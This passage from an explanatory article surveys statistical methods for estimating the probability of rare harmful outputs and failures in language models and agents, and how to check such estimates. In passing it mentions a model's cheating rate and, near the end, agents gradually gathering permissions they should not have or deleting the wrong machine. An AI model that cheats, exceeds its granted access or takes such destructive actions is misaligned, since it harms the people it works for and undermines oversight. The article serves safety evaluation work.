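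The best versions require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. Grouping by the harm score alone works without this access but was less accurate in most tests.

### One prompt, many prompts and the worst prompt

The estimates so far hold the prompt fixed and vary only the model's random choices. A low failure rate on one prompt does not show that the rate is low on other prompts, and an average over many prompts, like an average cheating rate, can be low even when one of the prompts is dangerous. If one prompt in 1,000 leads to failure half the time and the others never do, the average failure probability is 0.0005, but someone who finds that prompt can probably cause a failure within a few tries.

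*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts drawn from a population produce extreme replies. Its program, RareTrap, turns random numbers into short strings of tokens, uses them as prompts, and measures how long or repetitive the replies are. It then applies splitting. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of the next group pass the second, and 30 percent of the last group reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003.

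This method needs no access to the model's internals, so Eshra and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. However, the probabilities changed substantially when the team generated the prompts from a different model's vocabulary. People don't type random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

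Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how the worst case grows as a model receives more prompts. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. They then converted it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

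They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is particularly dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each independently have a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing a failure, it is 63 percent.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about harmful instructions were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes and models in their main test, 72 percent were that close. The average error in that test was 1.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), so the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A forecast that is usually good but occasionally off by a factor of several thousand is hard to use for a single release decision.

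Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a model can calculate directly. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete replies and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the forecasts rely on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, which would not be the case with an attacker who learns from each failed attempt.

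### Checking an estimate when the truth is almost unobservable

Researchers can judge these methods only on events whose probability they know from another source, usually a very large sample. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused Wu and Hilton's reference values, which come from about 4.3 billion samples for each type of input. Even that many samples contain only about four cases of an event with probability 10⁻⁹, so the reference value for such an event has a relative error of about 48 percent.

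Reference rates from smaller samples are even less precise. The rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in the story test comes from 13 toxic stories in about a million, so its relative error is 28 percent. The best weighted ensemble versions came within 5 percent of it on average, but with that much error in the reference, the closeness is partly luck. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that importance sampling with 1,000 samples usually agreed with counting 10,000. But 10,000 samples can't produce a rate between zero and 1 in 10,000, so the agreement gives little support to their estimates below that level.

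Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing events whose probability they could calculate more efficiently. As the model wrote an ordinary reply, they added up the probabilities it assigned to the target word at each step, until the word appeared or the reply ended. The average of this sum over many replies approaches the true probability that the word appears. Even replies without the word contribute to the estimate, so their reference probabilities had relative errors of about 1 percent even for the rarest events. Most real failures can't be broken down into word probabilities this way.

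Measuring error by squared relative error can make a method that misses every failure look better than one that sometimes overestimates, because an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 1. A logarithmic scale avoids this. As with OpenAI's ratios, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor count as equally bad, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Yang and colleagues report the logarithmic error that 95 percent of repeated estimates stay within, because an average over a limited number of repetitions can easily miss the rare, enormous errors of importance sampling.

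However, errors can't be averaged if one of them is infinite. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's honest best estimate gives the best expected score. At one setting, underestimates and overestimates that are off by the same factor receive about the same penalty. At another, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for one ten times too high.

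One paper compared four methods on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Its own method, which applies splitting to the model's internal activity, scored best on two of the three models and tied for best on the third when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates more, an older method scored best because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling over inputs often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens.

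Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling worked best in the same setting. This may be partly because they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the known probabilities of other tokens. The adjustment turns an estimate of zero into a usable number, but someone estimating the probability of a new failure has no known probabilities to adjust with.

Confidence intervals need a separate check of how often they contain the reference value. In the 12 tests with whole functions, the 95 percent intervals of Reichherzer and colleagues contained it ten times for reweighting and seven times for extrapolation. Reweighting did better on this measure even though its worst errors were much larger, so both coverage and error size are worth reporting.

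A fair comparison also gives every method the same budget, and the result can depend on whether that budget counts all samples or only those whose output is checked. For short pieces of code, Reichherzer and colleagues' method used about 14,300 checked samples, while a version of importance sampling that chose its altered model from checked samples used 56,100. Counting unchecked samples too, the totals were much closer, at 50,200 and 56,100. The number of checked samples is more relevant when checking is expensive, such as when experts have to read the replies.

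### From single replies to long tasks

None of these studies tested an agent that uses tools over many steps, so their results may not apply to such agents. In importance sampling, a run's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the original and altered models build up. Suppose each factor independently varies by about 10 percent around 1. Over 50 tokens, this adds 0.64 to the relative variance of the weights, which a few extra samples can offset. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds about 21,000, and reaching a relative error of 10 percent would take about two million samples. The longest replies in the study by Yang and colleagues had 50 tokens, while a coding agent can write thousands in one task.

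One possible remedy is to alter the agent only at the few decisions that matter, so that every other factor in the weight is exactly 1. This requires knowing which decisions those are, and it could miss a failure that begins with an apparently harmless step. If the original and altered agents work in the same simulated environment, each tool response has the same probability for both, so these probabilities cancel out of the weights. The estimate still depends on how realistic the responses are.

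Splitting avoids the problem of growing weights, but copying an agent in the middle of a task means copying every file and service it has changed. A similar obstacle led OpenAI to imitate its coding agent's tools. Choosing which runs to copy also requires a warning sign, such as an agent gradually collecting permissions it shouldn't have. An agent that deletes the wrong machine with its first command gives no such warning.
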